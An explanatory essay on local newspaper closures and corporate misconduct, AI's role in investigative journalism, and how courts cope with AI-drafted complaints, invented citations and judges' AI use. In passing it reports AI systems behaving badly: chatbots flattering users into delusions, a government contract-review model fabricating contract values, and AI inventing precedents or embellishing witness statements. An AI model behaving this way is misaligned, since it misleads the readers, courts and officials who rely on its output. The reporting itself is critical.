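If newspapers keep companies honest, companies should behave worse after a newspaper closes. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter tested this in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, using 33 closures of American daily papers between 2003 and 2015. They measured misconduct with Violation Tracker, a database of federal penalties of at least $5,000 against companies. The closures affected 1,357 factories, shops, mines and other facilities of listed companies in 49 counties.

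For each facility, the researchers compared the three years before the closure with the three years after it, then subtracted the change over the same years at facilities in the same state that had not lost a newspaper. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of statewide shocks such as a recession. Violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. In a smaller sample of 862 facilities that report their toxic releases to the EPA, releases rose by about 18.3 per cent after a closure.

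The gap between the 1.1 per cent rise in violations and the 15.2 per cent rise in penalties comes partly from how the researchers calculated them. Most facilities have no violations in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every figure before taking logarithms. The average facility had 0.16 violations a year, which became 1.16. A 1.1 per cent rise in 1.16 is about 0.013, so violations actually rose by roughly 8 per cent. Penalties are in dollars, so going from no fine to a typical fine of $15,000 is a very large increase on a logarithmic scale. A small increase in the number of facilities fined could therefore produce most of the 15 per cent rise. Heese and colleagues infer that violations also became more serious, but violations may only have become more common.

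Several findings count against the explanation that a town's decline caused both the loss of its newspaper and the fall in safety standards. Before the closures, violations at the affected facilities had followed the same trend as at other facilities. The increase came mainly in counties with few local papers, and at the facilities of large companies that the local press had often written about. Heese and colleagues also found that violations rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but has no obvious effect on how factories treat their workers.

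The study counts only violations that regulators detected. If newspapers had been alerting inspectors to problems, some violations would have gone unnoticed after a closure, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one. Workplace inspections did not change significantly, so extra inspections probably don't explain the rise. The toxic release figures partly avoid the detection problem because companies must file them whether or not an inspector visits, though companies can misreport.

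This is good evidence that a local newspaper deters companies from breaking existing rules, but weaker evidence that newspapers discover slow harms, because more than half of the violations concerned workplace safety and all of them broke existing rules. No rule covered PFOA when DuPont was releasing it. Heese and colleagues also cite a case study in which the local press was reluctant to criticise DuPont, which bought advertising and supported the community. American local papers got about 60 per cent of their income from advertising, and many of their readers worked for the companies the papers would have had to investigate.

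Some local papers did take on large companies. The *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver reported on fraud at the telephone company Qwest a year before the US financial regulator acted against it. The newspaper closed in 2009.

### Fewer visits to news sites

Local newspapers were in trouble long before AI chatbots became common. Their circulation in the United States fell by nearly half in the two decades to 2019, while Craigslist and other websites took their advertisers. Any effects AI has on the industry now come on top of these earlier losses.

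In *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, Flynn and Fischer (2026) cite estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that US visits to top news sites fell by 30 per cent, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. They attribute the fall to technology companies moving people from search engines and social media to AI interfaces, and connect it with layoffs and mergers among publishers. These dates probably exaggerate the trend, because November 2024 was the peak of the series, when Americans elected a president, and August is usually a quiet month for news.

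Chatbots alone probably account for only a small part of the decline in American traffic. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people surveyed internationally used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, so it is unlikely to explain much of the American decline.

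AI summaries in search results may matter more, because people see them without deciding to use a chatbot. Google leaves them out of some searches about breaking news and shows links to news reports instead, but it provides them for background questions. This is bad for coverage of slow harms, because someone who asks whether a chemical plant's emissions cause cancer is more likely to get a summary than someone who searches for news of an explosion there.

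Across 27 markets, 4 per cent of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the news source, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. People often misread these figures, which are percentages of everyone surveyed, including people who never use the service for news. Only 9 per cent used chatbots for news, so about four in nine of those users say they always or often click through. Because the 4 and 9 per cent figures are rounded, the proportion could be anywhere from 37 to 53 per cent.

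Respondents may also overstate how often they click. People who click through from a chatbot are more likely than search or social media users to say that they want to verify the news or learn about its source. But a reader who is satisfied with the chatbot's answer and doesn't click brings the newspaper no advertising income and doesn't see its requests to subscribe. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so chatbots can affect a newspaper's reputation as well as its traffic.

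It's hard to say how many fewer investigations newsrooms have done because of the lost visits. A newspaper with loyal subscribers can lose casual readers without losing much money, and some investigative newsrooms are funded mainly by donations. Newspapers that depend on advertising to large numbers of casual visitors are the most exposed.

### What AI does and what people check

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, runs a database of hearings, votes and political donations in California's legislature. As JournalismAI's *CalMatters* describes the process, software transcribes recordings of the hearings. Students then correct the transcripts and match each statement to a speaker, which the software could not do when the project began. Language models from OpenAI go through the transcripts and the text of bills and write "tip sheets" that point out anything unusual. CalMatters does not publish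 the tip sheets, which its chief executive, Neil Chase, compares to the notes in a reporter's notebook. Reporters discuss them with editors before using them as leads.

CBS's California stations used the database to investigate why popular bills kept disappearing. Parents who had lost children to fentanyl had campaigned for tougher penalties for dealers, but their bills died in committee although nobody voted "no". CBS News' *Digital Democracy* reports that an analysis of more than a million votes found that more than 2,300 bills had died without a vote in two years. No single abstention would have made the news, and a reporter watching one committee could easily have missed the pattern.

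The count does not show why each bill died. Some presumably had little support, or their sponsors gave up on them. CBS spent a year following the parents and examining how legislators had handled their bills. The reporters used the AI analysis to measure the scale of the practice and the parents' case to tell a story viewers could follow.

According to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper has a more general tool called Cheatsheet, which looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter uploads public records, video transcripts or social media posts and applies "recipes", AI procedures that the newspaper has vetted for tasks such as extracting quotations, translating or sorting. The results appear in rows for the reporter to review. For an article about people who became delusional while talking to ChatGPT, reporters used AI to trace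 themes across more than 3,000 pages of conversations. They also presented the same scenarios to other chatbots, which responded with similar flattery.

The newspaper tells reporters to treat AI output as leads and to check every quotation or finding against the original evidence before publication. This works well for quotations but is harder to apply to the newspaper's investigation of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which was filling the social network X with sexualised fake images. Reporters ran two image-recognition models over 525,000 images and concluded that at least 41 per cent of the posts probably contained sexualised images of women. Nobody could look at every image, so the accuracy of that figure depends on how often the models were wrong, which reporters can estimate by checking a random sample.

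Searching documents can be a small part of an investigation, as the Associated Press's work on American technology in Chinese policing shows. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that the agency used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents. Kang (2025), in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police*, describes the rest of the work, which took three years. Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist, had obtained more than 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company and former IBM partner. A whistleblower had taken a military contractor's classified papers out of China.

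Reporters checked the leaked material against telephone numbers and public company records, and three outside experts judged the classified papers authentic. The team also spoke to more than 100 sources. Most of the Chinese insiders spoke anonymously, and Chinese police stopped some of the reporters for questioning. The agency concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system. IBM and the other companies that replied said they had complied with all laws and export controls. As with the tobacco papers, the investigation depended on someone taking a risk to leak the documents.

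### Prizes, second readings and missed documents

In 2026, the agency was one of eight Pulitzer winners and finalists that disclosed using AI, the most since the organisers made disclosure compulsory in 2024. Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* reports that five of 45 finalists did so in 2024. The prizes' administrator, Marjorie Miller, accepts AI for research but has reservations about using it to write or edit entries.

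More is known about four of the eight projects. Some of this information comes from newsrooms' own accounts, such as Jeffers (2025) in *WSJ’s AI strategy*, and some from press coverage, including Allbritton (2025) and IT之家's *报告称2026普利策奖5个获奖和3个入围项目披露使用AI创新高* (2026).

| Newsroom | Material | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | Records of public meetings in Kerr County, Texas, where floods killed more than 100 people | Summarised every page and helped pick out references to earlier floods | Chose which records to search, then reported and wrote the story |
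| *Minnesota Star Tribune* | Hundreds of pages of a church attacker's diary, in imitation Cyrillic letters | Translated them in hours instead of weeks | Had language experts check the translation |
| Associated Press | Tens of thousands of leaked documents on Chinese surveillance | Searched them | Authenticated the documents and interviewed sources |
| *New York Times* | More than 10,000 documents on the US financial regulator's cryptocurrency cases | Checked how reporters had classified them | Read and classified everything first, over several months |

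Unlike the others, the *New York Times* had its reporters read everything before GPT-5 did. This saved no time on the first reading, but it gave the reporters a second set of classifications to compare with their own. If the two differed on a case, somebody could go back to the documents. Because the reporters had reached their view without seeing the model's answers, the check was more independent than in a newsroom that uses the model first and asks a reporter to approve its answers.

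Checking what a model finds also doesn't reveal what it missed. A reporter who looks up every quotation will catch an invented one, but won't see a memo that the search skipped. That memo might be the best evidence of a harm, or it might show that the company is innocent, in which case a reporter who published the accusation could lose a libel case.

Reporters can estimate how much the search has missed by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. If they read 500 and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of the rejected documents are relevant (a rule of thumb, 3 divided by 500). At that limit, 20,000 emails could still include up to 120 relevant ones. A collection the size of the US Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which the *New York Times* also searched with AI, could include about 18,000 relevant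 pages out of roughly 3 million. A larger sample narrows the range but requires more of the reading that the search was meant to save.

Prizes are a biased sample of what AI does for reporters, because newsrooms don win them for months spent on false leads. They do show that the method can work on difficult material. A review of 44 studies by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, includes an earlier example. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used machine learning to search over 100,000 documents from medical regulators and pick out roughly 6,000 cases in which a doctor had probably committed sexual misconduct. That is still a lot to read but manageable for a newsroom. Together, the cases exposed a failure by the regulators that might not have been visible in any single case.

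### Exposing harm done by algorithms

Reporters have also investigated harm that automated systems cause. In early 2025, for example, Sahil Lavingia used a language model to select contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He was an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that the Trump administration set up under Elon Musk, and had no background in health care or government purchasing. He wrote the first version of the program on his second day at work. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". The department had not disclosed that AI was involved.

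GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* explains how the news organisation ProPublica investigated the tool. A source brought internal documents to one of its reporters, Vernal Coleman, and later supplied the tool's code and some of its results on a memory card. A colleague who could read code, Brandon Roberts, found the model's instructions long and ambiguous. The model was supposed to judge how far each contract was from patient care, which it often had no way to determine. For example, it treated a device for lifting patients who can't move as remote from their care.

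ProPublica found that the model had also produced fabricated contract values, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands. Reporters then used public contracting websites to check which contracts the department had cancelled, and tried to speak to people who knew what the contracts were for. Lavingia gave an interview on the record after DOGE fired him.

This is strong evidence that the tool was bad, but it is less clear how much damage it did. The department had cancelled some 600 contracts, far fewer than the model had flagged, and both Lavingia and the department said that staff reviewed the list before any cancellations. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Without records of those decisions, outsiders cannot separate the model's mistakes from choices that officials would have made anyway. Democratic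 senators called for a federal investigation.

The *San Francisco Chronicle* investigated a much more diffuse harm. After wildfires, many Californians found that their insurance would not pay for rebuilding their homes. Each family could easily think it had bought the wrong policy. Reporters spent six months on the problem and, according to the Online Journalism Awards, found that at least four of the state's largest insurers relied on one program, 360Value, to set coverage limits for nearly all their customers. The program routinely underestimated the cost of rebuilding, often by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

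The underinsurance built up unnoticed because a limit that is too low does no damage until the house burns down. Verisk, which makes 360Value, told the San Francisco Chronicle (2025) that its estimates were only advisory and that homeowners were ultimately responsible for choosing their cover. Tobacco companies similarly argued that smokers had chosen the risk. The argument is even weaker here if an insurer presents 360Value's figure as the cost of rebuilding, since few homeowners can work out that cost themselves. The Chronicle's series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2026, and Medill's *Susie Neilson*, a profile of one of the reporters, credits the series with setting off an investigation in five states.

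ProPublica had the code, but reporters can sometimes test a system without it. CNTI describes a case in which Dutch researchers working with the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* created fake TikTok accounts and had an AI model behave like a user with particular interests. The platform inferred those interests within seconds and began recommending more material about eating disorders within minutes. A team could repeat such a test many times, which would be tedious for a person to do by hand. The test measures what the platform recommends, but it would take a study of real users to find out whether the recommendations make anyone ill.

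### Who can afford the rest of the work?

Whether AI leads to more investigations depends on how much money it saves and how much income newsrooms lose. Suppose an investigation costs $100,000, of which $20,000 pays for reading and sorting documents, and AI eliminates that $20,000 cost. A newsroom with $1 million to spend can then do 12.5 investigations instead of 10. If its budget also falls by 30 per cent, it can do only 8.75.

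In general, the number of investigations changes by a factor of

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *s*),

where *r* is the fraction of the budget that the newsroom loses and *s* is the fraction of each investigation's cost that AI saves. The number rises only if *s* is larger than *r*. With a 30 per cent fall in the budget, AI would have to save more than 30 per cent of the cost, after paying for the software and the extra checking. These figures are invented, and a 30 per cent fall in visits does not mean a 30 per cent fall in income. Editors who are short of money may also cut long investigations first, because a daily news site can survive without them for a while.

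AI saves much more time on some investigations than on others. For the Texas floods, the evidence was on a county website, and the *Wall Street Journal* published its story within days of the disaster. Jeffers, who runs the newspaper's data and AI team, writes that the number of transcripts and an old filing system had made a manual search impractical. For the Chinese surveillance story, the Associated Press would still have had to find sources on three continents even if its searches had been instant. AI therefore helps most with investigations of harms that have already left evidence in public records. Records of toxic releases, inspection reports and the minutes of planning meetings can all contain such evidence, and a small newspaper could now read far more of them than before.

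But reading records from a distance only partly replaces having a reporter in town. A factory does not publish what is said at its safety meetings, and an injured worker may never appear in an official document. Some of the studies that CNTI reviewed also found AI tools hard to introduce. People interviewed at 25 Dutch news organisations described reporters who could not explain to technical staff what they needed, and technical staff who planned months ahead while a story was still developing. A large newspaper can employ someone who understands both jobs, but a weekly with three reporters usually can't.

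Sharing tools would spread the benefit more widely. CalMatters has trained more than 60 reporters from other newsrooms to use its database and has extended it to Hawaii with a local partner. Axios' *Who won the 2026 Pulitzer awards for journalism* (2026) reports that local outlets still won more than a third of that year's prizes, although Miller noted that many others had closed. One well-run database could help dozens of the surviving outlets, but not towns that have lost their newspaper.

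The money for such projects can create a conflict of interest. CalMatters expanded with a grant from a programme that Google supports. Like many other newsrooms, it also depends on OpenAI's models, which it uses to produce its tip sheets. Nothing suggests that either company influenced its reporting on the legislature, but the grant would be more awkward if CalMatters wanted to investigate Google.

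Other funders pay for reporting on AI. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that finances journalism, says large technology companies are "capturing media through grantmaking". According to its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, nine journalists on five continents will spend ten months investigating AI's effects on their communities, with up to $25,000 each. That is at most $2,500 a month, which may be a substantial sum in Malawi but would not cover a reporter's salary in London, let alone legal fees if a company sued.

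Ten months is also a short time for a slow harm. CBS's California stations spent ten years investigating how the state stores and shares DNA from newborns' blood samples. Legislators responded with a bill, then quietly removed the part that would have made the state reveal who was using the DNA. The governor eventually signed a law to make the system more open. AI might have found the deleted clause in seconds, but CBS still had to be covering the story when the next bill came up.

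## Can courts still test evidence when lawyers, litigants and judges use AI?

Unlike a newspaper that publishes an injured worker's story, a court can order the employer to open its files and pay compensation, provided the evidence passes the court's tests. So far, AI has made it much easier to start a lawsuit in the United States, but not much easier to prove that a product harmed someone. Courts still catch many of the errors AI introduces, mainly because each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

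### How a court tests a claim

In American and British courts, each side searches for weaknesses in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find every error alone. Witnesses swear to tell the truth, can face prosecution for lying, and must answer the opposing lawyer's questions in cross-examination. Judges usually explain their rulings in writing, and if the losing side appeals, a higher court examines those reasons.

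The courts' checks on evidence depend on what people do. Opposing sides test each other's evidence properly only if both can afford to. An oath means less if a program wrote the statement and the witness only signed it. Written reasons show how a judge reached a decision only if the judge did the reasoning. Appeal courts mostly correct errors of law and tend to accept the trial court's view of the facts, so they are more likely to notice an invented precedent than a poor summary of the evidence.

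### More people sue without a lawyer

For about two decades, people without a lawyer, known as self-represented or "pro se" litigants, were involved in roughly 11 per cent of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million cases to show that the share then rose to 14.5 per cent in the 2024 financial year and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of other cases stayed about the same. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them.

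The courts also have more to read. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 per cent more docket entries (items filed or ordered in a case) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the larger number of cases. In cases handled by lawyers, entries per case rose by 23 per cent. Cases took no longer to finish than before. Judges and their staff have coped so far, but the records don't show whether each case now gets less of their attention.

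Shah and Levy looked for AI use in complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, by running a commercial detector on 200 randomly chosen ones from each year between 2019 and 2026. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. With a sample of 200, the true figure for 2026 could be between about 13 and 24 per cent. The sample came from an archive that has too few complaints by self-represented people, so if they use AI more than lawyers do, 18 per cent is an underestimate.

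Shah and Levy say they can't prove AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to the chatbots at once, so the researchers had no comparison group and could only compare the new figures with earlier years. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts offers another explanation in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Consumer debt and defaults have increased, and money trouble sends people to court. He notes that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession.

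Debt could explain some of the new credit and foreclosure cases, but it doesn't explain the growth in civil rights claims well. The recent rise is also far larger, reaching 79 per cent above the old average within three years, and all but six states exceeded their previous record. AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise. Nobody yet knows how many of these people would not have sued without a chatbot, and how many would have sued anyway and just used one to write the complaint.

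### Do AI-drafted cases fare worse?

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in about 2.8 million federal filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3 per cent of cases before ChatGPT and 16.9 per cent after it, including 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the 2025 financial year. Cohen-Sasson then checked 12,842 complaints by self-represented people for three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before 2022, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over the earlier rate. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

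The AI-flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others, but judges dismissed more of them.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Self-represented cases before and after AI | AI-flagged and other self-represented complaints, all after ChatGPT |
| Cases included | Those that ended within 180 days | Civil rights and certain other statutory cases that had ended |
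| Dismissed by a judge | 60% before, 63% after | 61.1% if flagged, 53.6% if not |
| Won by the self-represented side | Under 1% of all outcomes in both periods | 6.4% of judgments if flagged, 8.4% if not |

The two results can be reconciled. If about 14 per cent of complaints had a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall rate would rise by about 1 point. Shah and Levy found a rise of 3 points and described the mix of outcomes as broadly stable. A disadvantage for AI-drafted complaints could therefore easily go unnoticed in their totals.

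The gap of 7.5 points may be inflated, however, because Cohen-Sasson could only count cases that had ended. AI use grew every year, so the flagged complaints are more recent on average, and a recent case that has already ended must have ended quickly, often through dismissal. Shah and Levy avoid this bias by tracking every case for 180 days, though they miss later outcomes. The difference in win rates means very little, since 6.4 per cent is only 3 wins in 47 judgments.

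If AI-drafted cases do fail more often, the reason may be weak claims rather than the drafting. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of writing a complaint used to deter people with weak claims, whereas a chatbot removes that effort and tends to agree that the user has been wronged. Chatbots may also be better at adding citations than at setting out the specific facts a federal judge looks for. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently using AI. The court threw out her whole case, though Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

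Some of the newcomers do get settlements. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, though the terms are unknown and could mean a proper payment or a token one. Among the AI-flagged complaints that did not use a standard form, 79 per cent came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 per cent of the others. This is evidence against the idea that a few habitual complainers are causing the increase. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee fell from 42 to 36 per cent, so the growth doesn't seem to come mainly from the poorest.

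### Why suits over diffuse harms are different

Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" by how often people represented themselves before AI. The share of cases with a self-represented litigant rose sharply in the simple group, which includes civil rights and foreclosure, but barely changed in the complex group, which includes patents, insurance and product liability. Product liability law covers most injuries from dangerous products, and only 4 per cent of product liability cases involved a self-represented litigant before AI.

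Their figures also leave out mass litigation, in which federal courts group large numbers of claims about one product, as they did with those over PFOA. The study therefore provides little evidence about how AI affects the biggest suits over diffuse harms. Cohen-Sasson did find that the self-represented share of tort cases rose by 5.2 percentage points, but that category includes car crashes as well as toxic chemicals.

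There are good reasons to expect little change. A chatbot can help someone describe an illness and name a chemical company as the defendant, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the chemical can cause the illness and that it did so in this case. That usually requires expert witnesses, who charge for their time and face cross-examination. American federal courts also generally don't allow someone without a lawyer to represent a class of people, so self-represented neighbours can't easily combine many small claims into one large one.

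The standard of proof is a further obstacle. A civil plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by *R*, and we know nothing else about the patient, the probability that the exposure caused a given case is roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*.

For the asbestos workers in Doll's 1955 study, who had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, this gives 90 per cent. For a chemical that raises a risk from 1 to 1.1 per cent, it gives only 9 per cent. A court that followed this reasoning would therefore reject every individual claim over that chemical, however well written the complaint. A remedy for such a harm has to come from a regulator, or from a settlement like DuPont's over PFOA, which left scientists to decide whether the chemical caused disease.

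Self-represented claims could still help reveal a harm. If thousands of borrowers describe the same trick by the same lender, anyone who reads the complaints together may see a pattern that no single judge would. AI makes it feasible to read that many complaints, but it also makes them more alike, because people who describe their problem to the same chatbot may get the same phrases back. Similar wording is therefore no longer good evidence of similar experiences.

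### Invented precedents

American and British courts decide cases partly by following earlier rulings, so a lawyer who cites a ruling that does not exist misleads the court about the law. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The total was 2,334 on 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers dozens of countries but is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

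The number of recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, though other cases from that quarter may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The number does seem small for wholly invented rulings, given that self-represented people alone were involved in more than 41,000 new federal cases in 2025. But the database can only include errors that a court noticed and mentioned, and judges may mention them less as the novelty wears off.

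Most of the people involved have no lawyer. Of 50 entries that Charlotin dates between 13 and 26 January 2026, 30 concern self-represented litigants, 18 lawyers, one a prosecutor and one a judge. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee attributes 64 per cent of the entries in his British list to people without lawyers and 18 per cent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Some of these entries are only suspected uses of AI. Lee warns that the percentages don't show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how many filings each group made with AI.

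Courts usually give self-represented litigants a warning and expect more from lawyers. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the opponents' costs. A client with a genuine injury could also lose a case through no fault of their own. Charlotin's database gives "claim dismissed" as the outcome of one Tel Aviv case in which a lawyer cited an invented ruling.

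Software can now catch many of these errors. Charlotin built a checker, PelAIkan, that looks up the references in a document. In a Kansas case where the court had not established whether a brief contained invented material, PelAIkan found at least two fabrications and several misdescribed sources. A court could run such a checker on every filing at little cost, and so could the person filing it.

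A lookup works best when the ruling doesn't exist, and it is much harder to check whether a real ruling supports the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing were not in the cited cases. The lawyer's correction to the court removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. This lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty. To find such an error, someone has to read and understand the ruling, or use a model that can and then check the passages it points to. As models stop inventing cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be of this type, and fewer of them will appear in any database.

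### Statements the witness did not write

AI is more dangerous in witness statements than in legal arguments, because an opponent can look up a precedent but can't look up a witness's memory. Far fewer examples have come to light in witness statements, however. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the four-year sentence in place.

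Lawyers have always helped witnesses put their evidence in order, and a chatbot can do the same for someone who writes badly, but it may also add details the witness doesn't remember. In a case about a slow harm, the crucial evidence may be how often a worker handled a powder thirty years ago, or whether anyone wore a mask. If the worker remembers only "some dust", the chatbot may write "thick dust every day", and the worker may come to believe it. Cross-examination can expose the change, but most civil cases settle before anyone testifies. If the worker's own first account were kept, as a recording or rough notes, the other side could compare it with the final statement.

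### When the judge uses AI

A survey was sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work, and 22.4 per cent used it weekly or daily. The low response rate removes much of the advantage of a random sample over asking volunteers. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, about 14 per cent of the sample would be users, and if all of them did, about 91 per cent would be. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey does establish that at least 25 of the 502 judges used AI every week.

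AI errors have already reached published rulings. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it contained made-up quotations and misstated earlier cases. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools after the state's lawyers noticed that it named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. Both judges later told a US senator that a staff member had used AI, ChatGPT in one case and Perplexity in the other, and that the draft had gone out without the usual review.

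In both cases the parties' lawyers caught the errors within days or weeks. This is good evidence that opposing sides still work as a check, even on the judge. However, these lawyers were professionals with a reason to read every line. A self-represented tenant who receives a ruling full of citations will probably assume it is right. AI could help the tenant check it, if the tenant thinks to ask.

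Both rulings also contained mistakes that anyone could check. Omissions are harder to challenge. If a program summarised 300 pages of medical evidence for a judge and left out the one study that supported the plaintiff, a losing plaintiff might notice that the ruling did not mention it, but would struggle to show on appeal that the judge had overlooked the study rather than found it unconvincing.

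Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. Cohen-Sasson points out that litigants can adopt AI immediately, while courts must first consider purchasing rules, ethics and reliability. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990. Courts in California are piloting Learned Hand, an AI system built for judges. If such a system helped judges get through routine motions faster, they would have more time for disputed scientific evidence.

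A pilot should measure what the program leaves out as well as how much time it saves. In a random sample of cases, a law clerk could summarise the evidence without seeing the program's version, and the judge could then compare the two. The court could also send the program's summary to both sides before ruling. They have the strongest motive to find a missing study, and the judge could still take it into account.

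### Plaintiffs against richer defendants

AI might help injured people more by reading documents than by writing complaints. Minnesota obtained some 35 million pages from the tobacco companies. At a page a minute, one person would need almost 300 working years to read them. A defendant with a weak case can exploit this by handing over so much paper that the plaintiff's lawyers miss the memo that matters. Grossman and Cormack argued in 2011 that computer-assisted review could be more effective and efficient than having people read everything. Newer language models can also pick out a relevant memo that doesn't use the expected words.

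There is little direct evidence that this has changed who wins. The best example in the reporting on self-represented litigants is Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google. Zhong and his son sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected the son. About 80 lawyers and legal organisations would not take the cases. Zhong told Law360 Pulse that AI digests hundreds of pages of legal briefs and finds errors in the other side's filings. When the universities' lawyers threatened to seek their legal costs, he used it to help write a reply. The family has won some procedural victories, including partly defeating a motion to dismiss. But Zhong is an unusually well-equipped litigant, and surviving an early motion falls far short of proving discrimination.

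Whether cheaper document reading helps the weaker side also depends on what the stronger side does. Many American injury lawyers pay the costs of a case themselves and take a share of the winnings instead of an hourly fee. Suppose such a lawyer sees a 30 per cent chance of winning $5 million and would keep a third of it. The case is worth $500,000 to the lawyer on average. If it would cost $600,000 to bring, including $250,000 for reading documents, the lawyer will turn it down. If AI cuts the reading cost by $200,000, the total falls to $400,000 and the lawyer can take the case.

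If the defendant also uses AI to file more motions, and answering them costs the plaintiff's lawyer another $150,000, the total cost rises to $550,000 and the lawyer will turn the case down again. These figures are invented, but the rise in docket entries on both sides suggests that litigants are already using AI this way, or at least that each side is giving the other more to answer. Judges can limit the number and length of filings, which would preserve the savings on reading, but they have less control over what an epidemiologist charges.

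### When AI output is the evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 already requires expert evidence to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. The rule covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't clearly cover, for example, a witness who runs a facial recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works. The court can't put the program under oath and lawyers can't cross-examine it, so the usual means of exposing a bad expert are missing.

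A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same requirements to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The judiciary published a draft for comment in August 2025. In May 2026, after mixed responses, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft instead of putting it forward. The new draft would ordinarily require a party to bring an expert to explain how the system produces reliable results. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance.

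Critics doubt that parties are offering AI evidence without experts. In hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported searching the case law up to January 2026 and finding no example of anyone offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, called the original rule overly broad, according to the law firm Proskauer. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal trials. The witness and these two groups may both be right, because facial recognition is AI but not generative AI, and a search of published rulings misses evidence that nobody challenged.

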